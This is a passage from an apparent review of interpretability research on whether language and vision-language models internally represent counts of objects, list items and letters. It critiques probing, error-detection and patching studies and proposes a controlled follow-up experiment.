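The researchers also compared the weights of probes for the true count with those of probes for the model's answer, and found little overlap. They infer that the model represents the count in one set of directions and computes its answer from another. But two probes can have different weights and still read the same information. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two probes for the true count, each trained on a different half of the pictures.

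### Detecting errors and asking again

The same researchers trained detectors to predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer was wrong, and reached F1 scores above 90 percent for InternVL2. These scores may be weak evidence that the model has information about its own mistakes. InternVL2-1B was wrong about 74 percent of the time, so if F1 measures how well a detector finds errors, always predicting an error would score 85 percent.

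A detector can also learn that pictures with many objects are harder. The researchers think the detectors they trained on the model's image-processing part probably recognize visual complexity instead of errors. Detectors at the last text token could use the same shortcut, since the number of objects is easy to read there.

They then used the detectors to decide when to tell a model that its answer was definitely wrong and ask again. The largest improvement was for InternVL2-4B on pictures with mixed colours and shapes:

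| Which pictures the researchers asked about again | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| As many as the detector flagged, chosen at random | 45.7% |
| Those the detector flagged | 50.2% |
| All | 50.9% |

Most of the gain came from asking the model again, and using the detector to choose the pictures added 4.5 points. The method may be useful in practice, since it reaches nearly the same accuracy with fewer repeated questions. The gain isn't evidence that the model had the right count the first time, because the model processed the picture again before its second answer.

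### Letters in a word

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested twelve versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on 10,000 questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. Before instruction tuning, Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

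The researchers trained a separate linear classifier for each letter and tested it on words outside its training data. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for individual tokens reached more than 90 percent accuracy in the early layers, but probes at the last prompt position, where the model produces its answer, stayed below 80 percent. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count and lose some of it on the way to the answer.

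The results on individual tokens may reflect spelling more than counting. A token's spelling determines how many p's it contains, just as a numeral determines its value. If the token's hidden state contains information about its letters, a probe trained on the letter "p" can learn which parts of that information to add up. To answer the question, the model has to add up the right parts for whichever letter the prompt names. The weaker results at the last position are consistent with the model having the evidence for the count but not fully combining it.

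The averages over letters are also hard to interpret because the number of possible answers varies by letter. Each classifier covers only the counts for which the researchers could find at least 1,000 words. A common letter such as "e" may have five possible counts, while a rare one such as "q" may have only 0 and 1, so guessing is right half the time. Datta and colleagues did not use control tasks because their test words were all new. This rules out memorized words but not covariates such as word length.

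### Does a late layer suppress the answer?

For the second half of their claim, Datta and colleagues applied the output head to the states at each layer for about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly. They measured suppression as

Δp = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 9 percentage points in the final layer's attention heads and 8 in its MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, it grew by about 7.5 points in the final MLP.

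But the gap can grow without any suppression. Suppose the correct answer is 2 and the model answers "1". If the output head gives each answer a probability of 0.01 at an early layer, the gap is 0. If the final probabilities are 0.45 for "1" and 0.25 for "2", the gap is 0.20, even though the correct answer has become 25 times as likely. Because the researchers selected wrong answers, the gap had to end above 0. To show suppression, they would need to find that the correct answer's probability or score falls, or that the correct answer leads at an intermediate layer, as the list study found.

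The patching experiments don't cover the prompts where the model might have the count but not give it. The researchers copied states from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt about the a's in "apple" into one about the a's in "ada", and kept only pairs in which the model already favoured the correct answer to the original prompt. Copying the output of any single attention layer restored less than 5 percent of that preference. One head near the end of Qwen2.5-3B reduced the preference by 10 to 15 percent, which is some evidence of a component that works against the right answer. But Qwen usually answers "1", so 1 is probably the correct answer in many of these pairs, and the head may affect that default more than it affects counting.

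### An experiment to separate the three readings

The evidence favours different explanations for different tasks. For lists, a finished count is plausible in Qwen and Gemma because their own output heads can read the correct digit partway through, although the probe scores there could come from token position. For letters, partial evidence seems more likely than a finished count. For pictures, nobody has ruled out area as the explanation. Garcia's results at the last position are too accurate to come from a vague impression of quantity, but the model's failure to compare two animals suggests that it doesn't have a count it can use freely.

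To separate the readings, an experiment has to give the count another way to affect the model's behaviour. Lists work well because researchers can vary the length of the items. They could make lists of common words, rare words or random strings, all with the same number of items, then train a probe on one kind of list and test it on the others. They would then keep the lists for which the probe's count is right and the model's answer is wrong.

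The next step is to copy the probed state into a short prompt that doesn't contain the list, as Hasani and colleagues did with single items. The model then couldn't count the items again. The prompt would ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the number is greater than 10, so the model wouldn't need to write a digit. Finally, the researchers would change the count in the copied state from 11 to 7 along the writing direction and repeat the questions.

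For a list of 11 items that the model had counted as 12, the predictions are:

| Reading | Probe's estimate if the items take more tokens | "More than 10?" and "More than 11?" | Same questions after the edit to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished count | 11 | Yes, no | No, no |
| Partial evidence | 11 | No reliable pattern | No reliable change |
| Covariate | Rises | Answers follow length, if anything | No reliable change |

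If the model outputs "yes" to both original questions, the copied state probably encodes 12 in the form the model uses, even though a probe can decode 11 from it.

The experiment needs a positive control, because a copied state may fail to work in a new prompt for reasons unrelated to counting. The researchers should first copy states from lists that the model counts correctly. If the model can answer the questions from those states but not from the states of miscounted lists, then the probe is reading something in the miscounted lists that the model cannot yet use as a count.
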